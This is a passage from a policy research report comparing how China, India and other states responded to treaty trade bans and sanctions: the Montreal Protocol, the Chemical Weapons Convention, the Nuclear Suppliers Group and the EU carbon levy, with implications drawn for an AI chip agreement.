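An outsider could even escape the trade bans without joining, if a meeting of the members found that it fully complied with the treaty's cuts and had submitted data to show it. The 1987 text allowed only imports from such a state, but UNEP's current *Article 4* also allows exports to it. Reinstein traces this exemption to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the world trade treaty of the time, which did not let environmental restrictions discriminate among "countries where the same conditions prevail". If two countries had made the same cuts, members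 could not restrict trade with one of them just because it had not signed.

Reinstein remembers Colombia as the only country to which the exemption applied, but Victor (1996) reports in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* that by the end of 1995 the treaty's Implementation Committee had considered data from 22 states and accepted the data from 13. Some of these states may have been treaty members that had only failed to accept an amendment, since Article 4 treats such members as outsiders for the chemicals the amendment covers. The test was also lenient, because the committee had never tried to check whether any country's figures were accurate.

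### Ten more years for poor countries

Article 5 let developing countries make each cut ten years later than rich countries if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person per year. A country that went over this limit lost the extra ten years.

The ceiling was far above what China and India were using. According to the OECD, China consumed 46,600 tons of CFCs and halons in 1986. That was roughly 0.04 kilograms for each of its about 1.1 billion people, so China could have increased its use sevenfold before reaching the limit. India consumed only 2,390 tons. Rich members could also exceed their own production limits somewhat to supply developing countries' basic needs.

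By 1994 consumption had fallen by 88 percent in the European Community and to almost nothing in the United States. Over the same period it rose by 95 percent in China and 193 percent in India, though both were members for only the last part of that time. It therefore seems unlikely that the rich countries wanted to use the treaty to hold China back.

But the delay left poor countries using equipment that the rest of the world was abandoning. In 1997 African governments complained that imports of used refrigerators were prolonging their dependence on outdated technology, and asked for controls on the exporters.

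### What China and India asked for

Few developing countries took part in the Montreal talks. Reinstein says that American officials urged them to attend because they would need refrigerants as they grew richer. The officials tried especially hard to persuade South Korea, he says, but it did not attend. The states that stood to lose most from the trade rules therefore had almost no part in writing them, and one might expect this to have made them suspicious.

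China and India were both investing in CFCs. Talbot (1992), in *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol*, reports that China had put money into twelve CFC plants when fewer than one Chinese family in ten owned a refrigerator, and that India's CFC use was growing by 30 percent a year. A common CFC had cost 50 cents a pound in 1987, while one of its substitutes was forecast to cost $3, and switching would also mean paying for new equipment.

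At a conference in London in 1989, China's environment commissioner, Liu Ming-Pu, said that China would not take part unless it received support. According to Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, China proposed an international fund paid for entirely by the industrialised countries and wanted substitutes for CFCs "free of charge". Before China joined, a spokesman for its environment agency acknowledged that the Chinese, as a fifth of humanity, would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, but said that the call for modernisation was "so irresistible" that China would go on making the chemicals.

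India put more weight on fairness. Rich countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but consumed 88 percent of its CFCs, and Indian officials thought those who had caused the problem should solve it. They also worried about depending on foreign companies for chemicals that India could not make. Some of the first substitutes were due to be phased out within decades, so Indian firms might have to pay foreign suppliers to change technology twice.

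The members met again in London in June 1990. They agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000, with ten more years for developing countries, and set up what became the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. The United States had opposed new money until a few weeks earlier, and accepted the fund only with a clause stating that it set no precedent. The fund would have $160 million for its first three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined the protocol. Developing and industrialised countries each received seven of the fourteen seats on its executive committee, and a vote passed only with a two-thirds majority in both groups.

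Technology transfer was harder to settle. India disliked the 1987 text because it promised only that members would take practical steps to transfer technology. At the London meeting, delegates from India, Malaysia and other developing countries accused the United States of "economic imperialism". They argued that American firms had sold them CFC technology and that Washington was now forcing them to abandon it without guaranteeing them access to the alternatives. The industrialised countries refused to give up their companies' patents, but accepted that developing countries could appeal if useful technology did not arrive. The amended Article 5 states that developing countries' capacity to meet their obligations "will depend upon" the promised money and technology. Western companies also offered joint ventures in India.

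Maneka Gandhi, India's environment minister, still called the money inadequate, because India's share would be $40 million and the changeover might cost $600 million. But she and the head of the Chinese delegation both said they would recommend joining. China acceded in 1991 and India in 1992. Pfluger writes that both countries signed in June 1990. That is hard to reconcile with Talbot's account, written much closer to the events, in which the delegates promised only to recommend joining.

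### Imperialism is not quite containment

"Economic imperialism" is an accusation about motives, and the closest thing in Talbot's account to the containment reading. Pfluger describes a similar fear in India of "green imperialism", meaning the use of environmental rules for economic or political gain. Some Indian critics thought the treaty shifted blame from manufacturers such as the American company DuPont to millions of poor users.

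These critics feared that the West would profit from India's compliance by selling it a second generation of chemicals. An official who saw the trade rules as containment would have feared that the West would keep restricting India's trade even after India complied. The Indian government's demands fit the first fear. It asked for promises of technology and money on better terms, and it would have gained little from these if it expected the members to break them. It received some of what it wanted and joined.

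However, China and India could have distrusted Western motives and still joined, because the fund reduced their cost of complying. In the previous section's worked example, a lower cost of compliance makes joining more attractive at any level of suspicion. Talbot also relies largely on press reports, and Pfluger on earlier histories, so they would probably miss doubts that officials in Beijing or Delhi kept to themselves.

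### Why the trade bans aroused little suspicion

The most important reason is probably that the chemicals had little strategic value. China needed refrigeration to improve living standards, but no government thought that CFCs would decide a contest between great powers. A country could also give up CFCs and keep its refrigerators by changing the chemical inside them, and the two sides could bargain over the price of doing so.

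Substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals explain less of China and India's reaction than they seem to in hindsight. The OECD notes that companies developed them faster and more cheaply than anyone had expected, but in 1990 forecasts were still for high prices, and Western firms held the patents. The substitutes themselves aroused suspicion then, and the quarrel over "economic imperialism" was mostly about them.

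The trade rules applied to every state that stayed outside the treaty, but Reinstein acknowledges that he had a particular target in mind. He says the point was to send a message to countries "like Korea" that they would not gain commercially by staying out. If restrictions had applied only at home, foreign refrigerator makers could have kept using the cheaper chemicals and taken over the American market. But South Korea was an ally of the United States, and the aim was to stop it from undercutting members' companies, which did not require keeping it weak.

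The rich countries also accepted the first and deepest cuts. In 1987 American industries used a third of the world's CFCs, and goods and services worth $28 billion a year depended on the chemicals. A sponsor that wanted only to hold other countries back would have imposed heavy costs on its own industries. Cuts like these should help persuade a suspicious government that the aim is not containment, because they came early and other members could track them in the reported figures.

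The exemption for outsiders that complied also made the trade rules look less like containment, because an outsider could end the bans by changing its conduct, even if it never signed. The exemption came from trade lawyers and was not designed to reassure anyone. The members decided who qualified, and being strict might have weakened the effect, but they accepted more than half of the states they considered.

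The dates help to separate these influences from the effect of the money. The 1987 text already contained the exemption, the ten-year delay and the early cuts by rich countries, and it applied the same rule to every outsider, but China and India still refused to join. These features may well explain why the two governments did not see the trade bans as containment, but they were not enough to persuade them to join. In 1990 the parties added the fund and firmer promises on technology, and after that both governments moved toward joining.

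### How much the trade rules contributed

*International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996), by Duncan Brack of the Royal Institute of International Affairs, is the fullest study of the question. It concluded that the trade provisions contributed significantly both to attracting members and to limiting ozone depletion. The negotiators later disagreed about what the provisions were for. Some thought the main purpose was to bring states in, while others thought it was to stop factories from moving to countries outside the treaty, with wider membership as a side effect. If the second group was right, the best-known example of a trade rule that attracts members was not designed mainly to attract them.

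South Korea, which acceded in 1992, is the clearest case of a state joining partly because of the trade rules. Its production of the chemicals rose from 36 percent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 percent in 1990, and the OECD thinks it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates of the cost of adapting were much higher than the help it could expect from the fund, and it later agreed not to draw on the fund at all. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and staying out of the treaty put its access to American and European markets at risk.

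The OECD lists other reasons that applied to South Korea, including public concern about the ozone layer and signals from multinational companies that CFCs had no future. The trade threat still looks important, because the financial incentive to join was so weak. Much of the threat was never carried out. Most of the electronics at risk were made with CFCs but did not contain them, and members dropped the idea of restricting such goods in 1993, a year after South Korea had joined. South Korea's case supports Drezner's point that economic pressure often works at the stage of threats, and fits his finding that allies concede more readily than adversaries do.

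The evidence on China is mixed. Pfluger says its government wanted exporters to stay competitive and to keep trading with members. The OECD, citing Brack, reports that China's refrigerator exports fell by 58 percent between 1988 and 1991, while Chinese firms that had switched to CFC-free technology increased theirs. The ban on importing refrigerators from outsiders had not yet begun, so it cannot have caused the fall directly. Customers abroad were already turning away from CFCs, and exporters may have expected the ban. India had fewer such exporters, and two-thirds of its users of the chemicals were small or informal businesses. Pfluger nevertheless thinks the threat of trade sanctions, together with the money and technology, tipped India toward joining.

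He considers the payments the dominant factor for both countries. The OECD largely agrees. It says that the trade rules did not give countries enough reason to join if they had large home markets and could supply themselves, and that the fund was critical in bringing in China and India. Once those two had joined, the market outside the treaty was so small that almost every remaining country was better off joining too. This is close to Barrett's tipping point, except that the members had to pay the largest holdouts to join before the trade rules could bring in the others.

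The treaty's amendments offer another rough check on whether trade bans encourage states to join, since each has its own members and its own bans. By September 1997, 163 countries had joined the original treaty, 116 had accepted the London Amendment and 72 had accepted the Copenhagen Amendment. Some of the difference arises because the later agreements had been open for less time. But the Copenhagen trade ban then in force covered only a group of chemicals with no identified uses, so countries outside the amendment lost nothing from the ban and it gave them little reason to join.

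### Suspicion among the founders, and doubts about trade law

The governments that questioned each other's commercial motives were the rich ones. The European Community wanted the treaty to limit production only. About 40 percent of European output went abroad, so under a production limit European companies could have supplied their home market by cutting exports. Reinstein thought this would give them "a lock on the global market". The United States wanted to limit consumption, and the treaty ultimately limited both.

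Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, believed that the Europeans were protecting Imperial Chemical Industries, a British company that did not yet have substitutes for CFCs. The Europeans had grounds to suspect the Americans of protecting DuPont, the largest American producer. DuPont had said in October 1986 that it could have alternatives on the market within about five years, and a rapid phase-out would favour companies that were ready for it. Some Europeans did mistrust American tactics. Victor reports that when the United States proposed an elaborate non-compliance procedure late in the talks, they took it for an attempt to clutter the agenda. None of this prevented an agreement, because both sides took part in the negotiations and each could insist on terms that protected its own industry.

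Lawyers doubted that the trade bans were compatible with GATT, which required governments to treat all members alike and generally prohibited bans on imports and exports. GATT made an exception for measures to protect health or conserve natural resources, provided they were not arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. The Protocol exempted outsiders that complied with its controls, which made it easier to argue that this exception applied, because the bans then depended on what a country did and not simply on whether it had signed. No outsider brought a case, but that does not prove the bans were lawful. By 1997 only 24 countries, with about 120 million people in total, remained outside, and none was a significant producer or consumer of the chemicals. A treaty with large, aggrieved outsiders might have faced a challenge.

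### The limits of a favourable case

Drafters of other treaties still use Montreal as a model. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note for negotiators of a treaty on plastic pollution, cites it among precedents for trade rules that encourage states to join and discourage free-riding. But Pfluger thinks other problems are unlikely to follow the same course without clear and affordable payments, balanced by a threat of sanctions.

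In October 2016, the treaty's members used its trade rules again in the Kigali Amendment, which limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes for CFCs that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. *A treaty that actually works on climate change* (Brack, 2016) describes delegates applauding the agreement. The amendment adds HFCs to Article 4, so once its trade clause takes effect, members must ban HFC trade with any state that has not accepted the new limits. China and India were already members when the treaty extended its trade bans in this way, which suggests that the bans carried little stigma among states inside the treaty. But the amendment repeats most of the conditions that made the original treaty easy to accept, so it adds little evidence about less favourable conditions.

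Because so many of those conditions occurred together, nobody can tell from Montreal how many of them a treaty could do without. The protocol shows that a trade bar against outsiders need not look like containment, and that governments which resent a treaty's terms may still join if somebody pays. It cannot show how a rival would react if members withheld something important to its military power. The closest case in the talks was halons, which both the Soviet Union and the United States wanted for fire protection in military aircraft. Negotiators never found out whether either country would have given them up under threat of a trade ban, because the phase-out agreed in 1990 exempted specialised uses such as aircraft firefighting systems.

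## Chemical weapons, nuclear supply and carbon tariffs: other cases of denied or penalised trade

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since April 1997, is a harder test than the ozone treaty because some of the goods it withholds from outsiders can be used in weapons. Almost every state has joined it. But India has never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), although exporters denied it most nuclear fuel and equipment for about three decades. The European Union wrote its carbon levy alone, outside any treaty, and the levy charges for trade instead of forbidding it.

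### Three lists of chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans chemical weapons for every member and sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Rautenbach and Kumar explain the trade rules for each schedule in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*. Both work for the treaty's own body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

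Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains warfare agents such as sarin, and chemicals one step away from them, which have little or no civilian use. Members may send these only to other members, in small amounts, for research, medicine or protection against attack, and must notify the OPCW 30 days ahead. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with modest civilian markets, such as thiodiglycol, a textile-dyeing chemical that is also an ingredient of mustard gas. For the treaty's first three years, members could sell these to outsiders if they obtained a certificate stating how the buyer would use them. Since 29 April 2000, members may not sell them to outsiders or buy from them. Schedule 3 chemicals, such as the phosgene used to make plastics, have large civilian markets, and outsiders can still buy them with a certificate that names the users and rules out resale.

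The restrictions are therefore strictest where they block the least ordinary trade. An AI treaty couldn't follow this pattern, because the chips its members would most want to withhold are also the ones that companies most want to buy.

Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the CWC has no exemption for non-members that comply. A state that destroyed all its chemical weapons but did not join would still be unable to buy any chemical on its first two schedules. Even so, 193 states have joined. Rautenbach and Kumar credit the trade measures with promoting universal membership, but they give no figures, and as OPCW officials they have an obvious interest in the claim. Some better evidence comes from the United States, where the chemical industry supported ratification during the Senate's 1997 debate, partly because its companies would have lost export sales if the country had stayed out.

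The trade rules had much less effect on states that saw chemical weapons as part of their security. Syria joined only in 2013, thirteen years after the Schedule 2 ban began, when the United States was threatening air strikes over a sarin attack near Damascus. Israel signed the treaty in 1993 but has not ratified it. Egypt has long tied its refusal to join to Israel's nuclear weapons, a dispute that a ban on buying a few tons of dye ingredients was unlikely to settle.

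### Restrictions that outlast joining

Developing countries have complained for decades about chemical export controls, mainly those of the Australia Group, a supplier club that works alongside the treaty. It began in 1985, after a UN investigation into chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war found that ingredients and equipment had come from Western countries. It has grown from 15 states to 42, plus the EU, according to *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025). Members agree on common lists of chemicals, germs, toxins and manufacturing equipment that need an export licence, and each government decides which licences to grant.

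Joining the CWC does not exempt a state from these controls or make it a member of the group. An applicant must be in good standing with the chemical and biological weapons treaties, make, export or tranship controlled goods, and run an effective export control system. Every existing member must also agree to admit it. Only Mexico and India have joined since 2007. A state can instead declare that it will follow the group's rules without joining, but only Kazakhstan has done so. Brockmann thinks other states may be put off because this looks like second-class membership.

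During the CWC negotiations, non-aligned states argued that the treaty would make such controls inadmissible among its members, because Article XI protects peaceful trade in chemicals. The group's members partly conceded in August 1992, promising to review their controls with the aim of removing them for CWC members that fully complied. *The Australia Group and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a September 1993 editorial in a specialist bulletin, called the group a stop-gap and warned that even fully compliant states would see it as discriminatory unless it broadened its membership. The group then had 25 members, none of them African and only one each from Asia, Eastern Europe and Latin America.

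The Australia Group broadened somewhat but never wound down. Its members were still harmonising their export controls when they held their annual meeting in Paris in June (Australia Group, 2026). They had promised only a review, and a licence requirement is much milder than a ban. But a government that read the 1992 statement as a promise to end the restrictions on states that joined the treaty would have reason to doubt a similar promise about chips. According to The Trench's *The Australia Group and the prevention of the re-emergence*, many developing countries came to see the group's work in the 1990s and 2000s as incompatible with disarmament.

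The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing states outside the great-power blocs, now speaks jointly with China at OPCW meetings. In March 2026, their *Statement on Behalf of the Members of the Non-Aligned Movement* (2026) urged states outside the Chemical Weapons Convention to join without delay, adding that non-parties "should not derive any benefit therefrom". It also called for the removal of discriminatory restrictions on fellow members, including "unilateral coercive measures", which it said were damaging trust. Both passages also appear in their *Statement on Behalf of the Members of the Non-Aligned Movement* (2025), so they seem to be settled positions.

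China and many non-aligned states thus accept, at least officially, that outsiders should not receive the benefits of a weapons treaty, but they object when states that have joined still face restrictions. MIRI's draft AI agreement would invite this objection, because a member that complies with it could still be refused chipmaking machines.

However, the statements don't mention the trade bans specifically, and the outsider they discuss most is Israel, which they condemn at length. These governments lose little by denying benefits to Israel, and they might like the principle less if it applied to one of them.

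China has also taken the complaint to the UN General Assembly, which adopted Chinese resolutions on the "peaceful uses" of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls such uses "the legitimate right of all countries" and cites Article XI. Brockmann reports that many states understood the resolutions as criticism of the supplier clubs, and attributes their wide backing to old grievances about sanctions, licensing decisions and other barriers to supply, and to the rivalry between China and the United States. No member of the Australia Group voted for any of the resolutions. India, a member since 2018, abstained each time, while Kazakhstan, which follows the group's rules but has no seat, voted in favour each time. Two countries are too few to show that a seat changes a government's attitude, and India has its own reasons not to support Chinese initiatives.

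China's conduct under the CWC is better evidence than its speeches. It was an original member and has received more OPCW inspections than any other state, according to China's State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). It had received 701 by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. In 2023, China and 14 other members asked for an end to "excessive restrictions" on developing countries' peaceful use of chemicals, but China stayed in the treaty and continued to admit inspectors.

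This is good evidence that Beijing doesn't treat every treaty with inspections and a trade bar as containment. However, joining the CWC didn't require China to give up anything it was counting on in its rivalry with the United States, whereas a treaty limiting advanced AI would.

### India and "nuclear apartheid"

In May 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada, the United States, the Soviet Union and four other exporters then began meeting in London to agree on common conditions for nuclear sales, and these meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). In 1992 the group tightened its main condition, requiring every buyer except the five recognised nuclear powers to accept international safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. India would not accept inspectors at its military sites, so it remained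 cut off from most of the trade.

After India tested nuclear weapons again in May 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, explained the decision to foreign readers in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998). He argued that the NPT arbitrarily divided the world into states that could have nuclear weapons and states that could not, and that many of the states without them were still protected by another country's. He counted NATO and its partners, the Americas, Japan, South Korea and Australasia as protected in this way, which left only Africa and southern Asia without such protection. By "nuclear apartheid" he meant these unequal standards of security.

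Singh's argument was mostly about China and Pakistan, though the phrase sounds like a complaint about being denied technology. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 (Singh calls it an attack) and tested its first bomb in 1964. India sought security guarantees from other powers and got none. Singh also accused China of helping Pakistan develop nuclear weapons, in violation of the NPT, while Washington did little about it. Access to foreign reactors would not have solved any of these problems. India's stated terms were universal disarmament or equal security for all states.

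Not all Indians accepted this account. A critic writing in Himal Southasian after the tests argued that India had been safer in early 1998 than ten years before, thanks partly to better relations with China. He dismissed talk of fighting nuclear apartheid as an excuse made by the bomb's apologists. If he was right, we can learn even less about why India acted from its language of discrimination.

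### Would India have stayed out anyway?

India decided against signing the NPT in 1968, six years before its first nuclear test and before the NSG existed, so the group's denial of nuclear trade cannot have caused the refusal. Denial could still have hardened India's position afterwards, and there are some signs that outside pressure did.

Singh's best example is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not a trade restriction. The treaty can take effect only after 44 named states have ratified it, and one of them was India, which had said it would not sign. Singh called this clause coercive and listed the treaty, with the permanent extension of the NPT in 1995, among the developments that had narrowed India's choices. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, which fits the idea that pressure to join can backfire. But Singh was defending his government's recent decision to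 test, so he had a reason to blame foreign coercion.

Denial also encouraged India to rely on itself. It designed and built reactors based on the Canadian model and developed its own supply of heavy water and fuel, much of it outside international inspection. The theory of weaponized interdependence would predict this response from a state that feared another cut-off. The programme was slower and more expensive than it would have been with imports, but it left foreign suppliers with less control over what India did.

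Other explanations of the 1998 tests put less weight on the exporters' actions. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests to a new consensus among Indian leaders that the country needed nuclear weapons, and to a public desire for international recognition. By its account, another Indian government might well have tested eventually. In a book chapter published online by Brookings (2016), Strobe Talbott, who negotiated with Singh for the United States after the tests, describes them as the product of long-running differences over the rules.

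India would probably have stayed out of the NPT even if nobody had restricted its trade. Joining meant giving up the nuclear option while China kept its weapons, and access to uranium could not make up for that. The restrictions may have deepened India's resentment and made its industry more independent, but India had little interest in joining anyway.

India's attitude to chemical weapons supports this view. It was an original member of the CWC, admitted having a stockpile and destroyed it by 2009. Singh cited India's membership as proof that it supported treaties that were comprehensive and did not discriminate. The CWC also denies trade to outsiders, so India did not object to such rules in principle. It rejected a treaty that let five other states keep the weapons it was asked to renounce. But nuclear weapons also mattered far more to India than chemical ones, so it is hard to say how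 much of the difference in its attitude came from that unequal treatment.

### The 2008 waiver

In September 2008, after a long American campaign, the NSG exempted India from the rule that a buyer must put all its nuclear facilities under safeguards. In return, India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military programme, open the civilian ones to inspection, continue its moratorium on testing and follow the group's export rules. A uranium shortage was forcing Indian reactors to run well below capacity at the time, so the long denial of nuclear trade probably helped to obtain these concessions, but India kept its weapons and did not sign the NPT.

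The waiver also showed other states that a holdout could regain its trade if a powerful member wanted it as a partner. Washington saw India as a partner in Asia and a counterweight to China. Pakistan, which had also stayed out of the NPT and tested nuclear weapons in 1998, asked for similar treatment and did not get it. The difference was defensible, since a Pakistani scientist had run a network selling nuclear technology abroad. But a state that already suspected the suppliers' motives could conclude that alignment with Washington counted for more than obeying the rules. Members of Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would be similarly tempted to exempt a useful partner.

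India later joined three other export-control groups: the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods in 2017, and the Australia Group in 2018. All three would once have counted India among the states to be watched. India has not been able to join the NSG, where every member must consent. China, a member since 2004, has led the opposition, largely because India has not signed the NPT. China criticises supplier groups at the UN, but it has defended the NSG's entry rules against India, a rival.

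### The European carbon levy

The EU makes many of its factories and power stations buy allowances for the carbon dioxide they emit. To stop production from moving to places where emissions are free, it also charges importers. This charge, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. From October 2023 importers only had to report emissions, but they owe money on goods brought in since January 2026.

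An importer pays according to the emissions from making the goods, at the price of a European allowance, minus any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. Suppose that an allowance costs €70 per ton of carbon dioxide, and that making a ton of foreign steel released two tons. If the exporting country has no carbon price, the importer owes €140. If that country charges its steelmakers €20 a ton, its treasury collects €40 and the importer owes €100. If it matches the European price, the levy disappears and the foreign treasury keeps the full €140. (The numbers are illustrative, and they ignore the free allowances that European producers still receive, which reduce the levy until the EU phases them out in 2034.)

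This gives a foreign government a reason to tax its own industry, since otherwise the EU collects the money. The levy is aimed at emissions more than at governments, because a low-carbon steelmaker in a country with no carbon price owes the EU little. Nordhaus's climate club would instead put the same tariff on everything from a non-member.

China and India have both opposed the European Union's carbon border levy. In July 2021, soon after the European Commission proposed it, a spokesman for China's environment ministry called it a unilateral measure that dragged climate policy into trade and broke World Trade Organization principles. At the 2022 UN climate conference, China, India, Brazil and South Africa said in a joint statement that countries must avoid carbon border taxes, calling them discriminatory and likely to increase mistrust. India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, criticised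 the levy in 2024 as unilateral and arbitrary. Indian officials also argue that poor countries should not have to pay the same carbon price as rich ones, which have caused much more of the warming.

These are mostly accusations of protectionism. Critics suggest that Europe wants to shelter its steelmakers and raise money, and that it has no right to set climate policy for others. Their complaints resemble India's about "economic imperialism" in 1990, and are quite different from the belief that Europe wants to limit a rival's power.

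Both governments extended carbon pricing while they protested against the levy. In 2023, India adopted rules for a carbon credit market that was to cover steel, aluminium and cement, among other industries. In March 2025, China announced that its national carbon market would expand beyond power stations to the same three industries. Turkey, which sells a great deal of steel and cement to the EU, passed a law providing for a carbon market in July 2025. The timing and the choice of industries suggest that the levy had some influence, probably most in Turkey.

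China had planned for years to add heavy industry to its carbon market, and India was building on an older scheme for trading energy savings, so the EU's levy was not the only reason for their carbon pricing plans. Both countries also charge, or plan to charge, much less for carbon than the EU does. The levy may have sped up these plans, but it's hard to show that either government would have dropped them without it.

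### The cases side by side

The table separates the CWC from the Australia Group, because states responded to them so differently.

| Restriction | Strategic value of the good | Who wrote the rule | Does compliance end it? | Are members bound too? | How critics or targets described it | Did they join or comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol's trade bans | Low | Treaty members, with few developing states present in 1987 | Yes, even without joining | Yes, and rich members cut first | Costly and unfair; "economic imperialism" | Yes, China and India after the offer of a fund |
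| CWC's trade bans | Moderate, with small civilian markets for the banned goods | States negotiating a global treaty | Only if the state joins | Yes, equally | China and non-aligned members say outsiders should get no benefit | Nearly all joined |
| Australia Group's controls | Moderate | A club of suppliers, mostly Western at first | Not automatically | Yes, by the same weapons bans | Discriminatory; contrary to Article XI | Critics stayed in the CWC, but few entered the club |
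| NSG's conditions for India | Very high | A club of suppliers | On paper, if India accepted full safeguards; in practice a waiver relaxed them | Unequally, since five states keep their weapons | "Nuclear apartheid", a charge aimed at the wider nuclear order | India never joined the NPT, but accepted some limits in 2008 |
| EU carbon levy | Low | The EU alone | Yes, if the exporter pays an equal carbon price at home | Yes | Unilateral protectionism | Both China and India extended carbon pricing while objecting |

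States complained mostly about trade restrictions they had not helped to write. They accused the suppliers and the EU of discrimination or unilateralism, but objected much less to trade bans in treaties they had helped to negotiate. Developing countries have even asked for such measures. In the negotiations on the Cartagena Protocol, an agreement on trade in genetically modified organisms, they saw trade measures as the "teeth" that would make it work, according to *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*. The Montreal Protocol fits this pattern less well, because China and India had little part in writing the 1987 text, although they were able to bargain over the terms before they joined.

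Governments complained even when they could avoid a penalty by complying. China and India denounced the carbon levy, although its terms for avoiding the charge are the clearest of the five and any finance ministry can check the formula. Such terms may have more effect on what governments do afterwards than on whether they complain, since a state that can reduce the charge by its own action has a reason to try.

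The strength of a government's objections was a poor guide to whether it joined or complied. China objected to the Australia Group for years while accepting hundreds of chemical inspections. India's lasting refusal to join the NPT involved both unequal obligations and a weapon that India thought it might need for its defence, so it can't show which mattered more. But Egypt and Israel have stayed outside the CWC, whose obligations are the same for everyone, which suggests that a strong security motive can be enough to keep a state out.

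Three cases, or five rows with Montreal and the Australia Group counted separately, cannot support much more than that. The table has almost as many explanatory columns as rows, so several different explanations would fit equally well. The rows also aren't independent, since China and India appear in nearly all of them and carried grievances from one negotiation to the next. AI chips are difficult because they have both military importance and a mass market, and none of these cases combines the two. Nuclear materials have great strategic value but relatively few civilian buyers, and the EU's levy falls on ordinary goods that no government regards as decisive in a contest between great powers.

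## Experiments and statistics on how targets react to sanctions

Nobody can observe how China would have responded to the same trade rule from a different sponsor, because each treaty happened only once. Survey experiments can make that kind of comparison, at least for opinion. Researchers describe a sanction to randomly chosen groups of people, change one detail between the groups, and compare the answers. Most of these experiments look for a "rally around the flag", a rise in support for a government under foreign pressure. People might rally because they see the sanction as containment, or out of pride or anger.

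### Russians and the reason for sanctions

*Do Economic Sanctions Cause a Rally around the Flag?* (Frye 2017) reports two nationally representative surveys in Russia, of 2,000 people in November 2016 and 1,600 in January 2017. Interviewers first reminded some respondents that the United States or the European Union had imposed sanctions on Russia. Respondents then rated their support for the Russian leadership from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive).

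| Survey | What respondents heard first | Average support for the leadership |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Nothing | 3.52 |
| November 2016 | US sanctions | 3.40 |
| November 2016 | EU sanctions | 3.46 |
| January 2017 | Nothing | 3.59 |
| January 2017 | US sanctions | 3.71 |
| January 2017 | US sanctions in response to the annexation of Crimea | 3.95 |

The simple reminders had no statistically significant effect, and whether the sender was American or European made almost no difference. This is weak evidence about how people would react to a neutral sponsor, since both senders were Western and were punishing Russia for much the same conduct. Mentioning Crimea raised support by 0.36 points. Frye concludes that Russians were rallying behind the annexation, which was very popular, rather than against the sanctions. By the same logic, a country's public might be fairly indifferent to a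 chip ban that punished the country for refusing safety inspections, but react more strongly to one aimed at an admired national AI company.

The sanctions did hurt the reputation of the United States among Russians. In the first survey, those who heard about the sanctions rated the country 1.92 out of 5, compared with 2.10 among those who did not, and the second survey gave similar results. The drop came mainly from supporters of President Putin and did not appear among people more sceptical of him, according to The Moscow Times' *Crimea, Economic Sanctions and Rally Around the Flag in Russia* (2024).

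In January 2017, another group heard that many experts expected Donald Trump to weaken the sanctions once he took office. They rated the United States 0.31 points above the baseline. Frye takes this as a sign that the resentment fades when people expect relief, which would be encouraging for a treaty that lifts its trade restrictions when a state joins. But the prompt also reminded Russians of Trump, and some may have rated the United States higher because they liked him.

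Frye also suggests that the public did not rally because the sanctions were narrow and affected ordinary Russians little. A ban on AI chips alone might also go unnoticed, but people would probably notice MIRI's draft agreement because it also controls outsiders' supply of the chips in ordinary phones.

### Allies, majorities and rights of appeal

The sender's identity mattered more in Israel. Grossman, Manekin and Margalit's *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries* studied opinion there after the EU decided in 2015 to label goods from Israeli settlements in the West Bank. The decision increased hostility towards Europe and support for hardline policies. In an accompanying experiment, Israelis were likely to favour concessions only if a close strategic ally imposed a comprehensive boycott. American-led chip restrictions might therefore influence a friendly government more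 than China's, though a friendly government may give in because it depends on America, without trusting American motives any more than before.

The closest test of a multilateral label comes from inside the EU. *In defense of international sanctions*, by Blauberger, Makaradze and Spilker, surveyed 2,000 people each in Hungary and Poland in March 2023, when the EU was accusing both governments of undermining the rule of law. Each respondent compared five pairs of possible EU sanctions on their own country. The researchers varied the accusation, the number of member states in favour, the domestic opposition's position, the origin of the complaint, the government's procedural rights and the size of the funding cut.

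In both countries, respondents preferred sanctions that 20 of the 27 member states supported to sanctions with 15 supporters, but they liked sanctions with 25 supporters least of all. The researchers suggest that near-unanimity made people feel their country was being cornered. This explanation is only a guess, because they arrived at it after seeing the results, but the pattern was almost identical when they repeated the experiment in Bulgaria. A long list of signatories to an AI treaty might likewise alarm the last holdouts rather than reassure them.

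The stated reason for sanctions affected whether people accepted them more than the legal process did. Hungarians and Poles were most willing to accept sanctions for undermining the courts, while Bulgarians preferred sanctions for misusing EU money. The researchers think this is because Hungary and Poland had already had long public debates about their courts. A right to appeal to the European Court of Justice made sanctions more acceptable in Poland, but procedural rights made little difference in Hungary or Bulgaria. Hungarians and Poles also did not care whether the accusation came from a routine annual report on every member state or a special report on their own.

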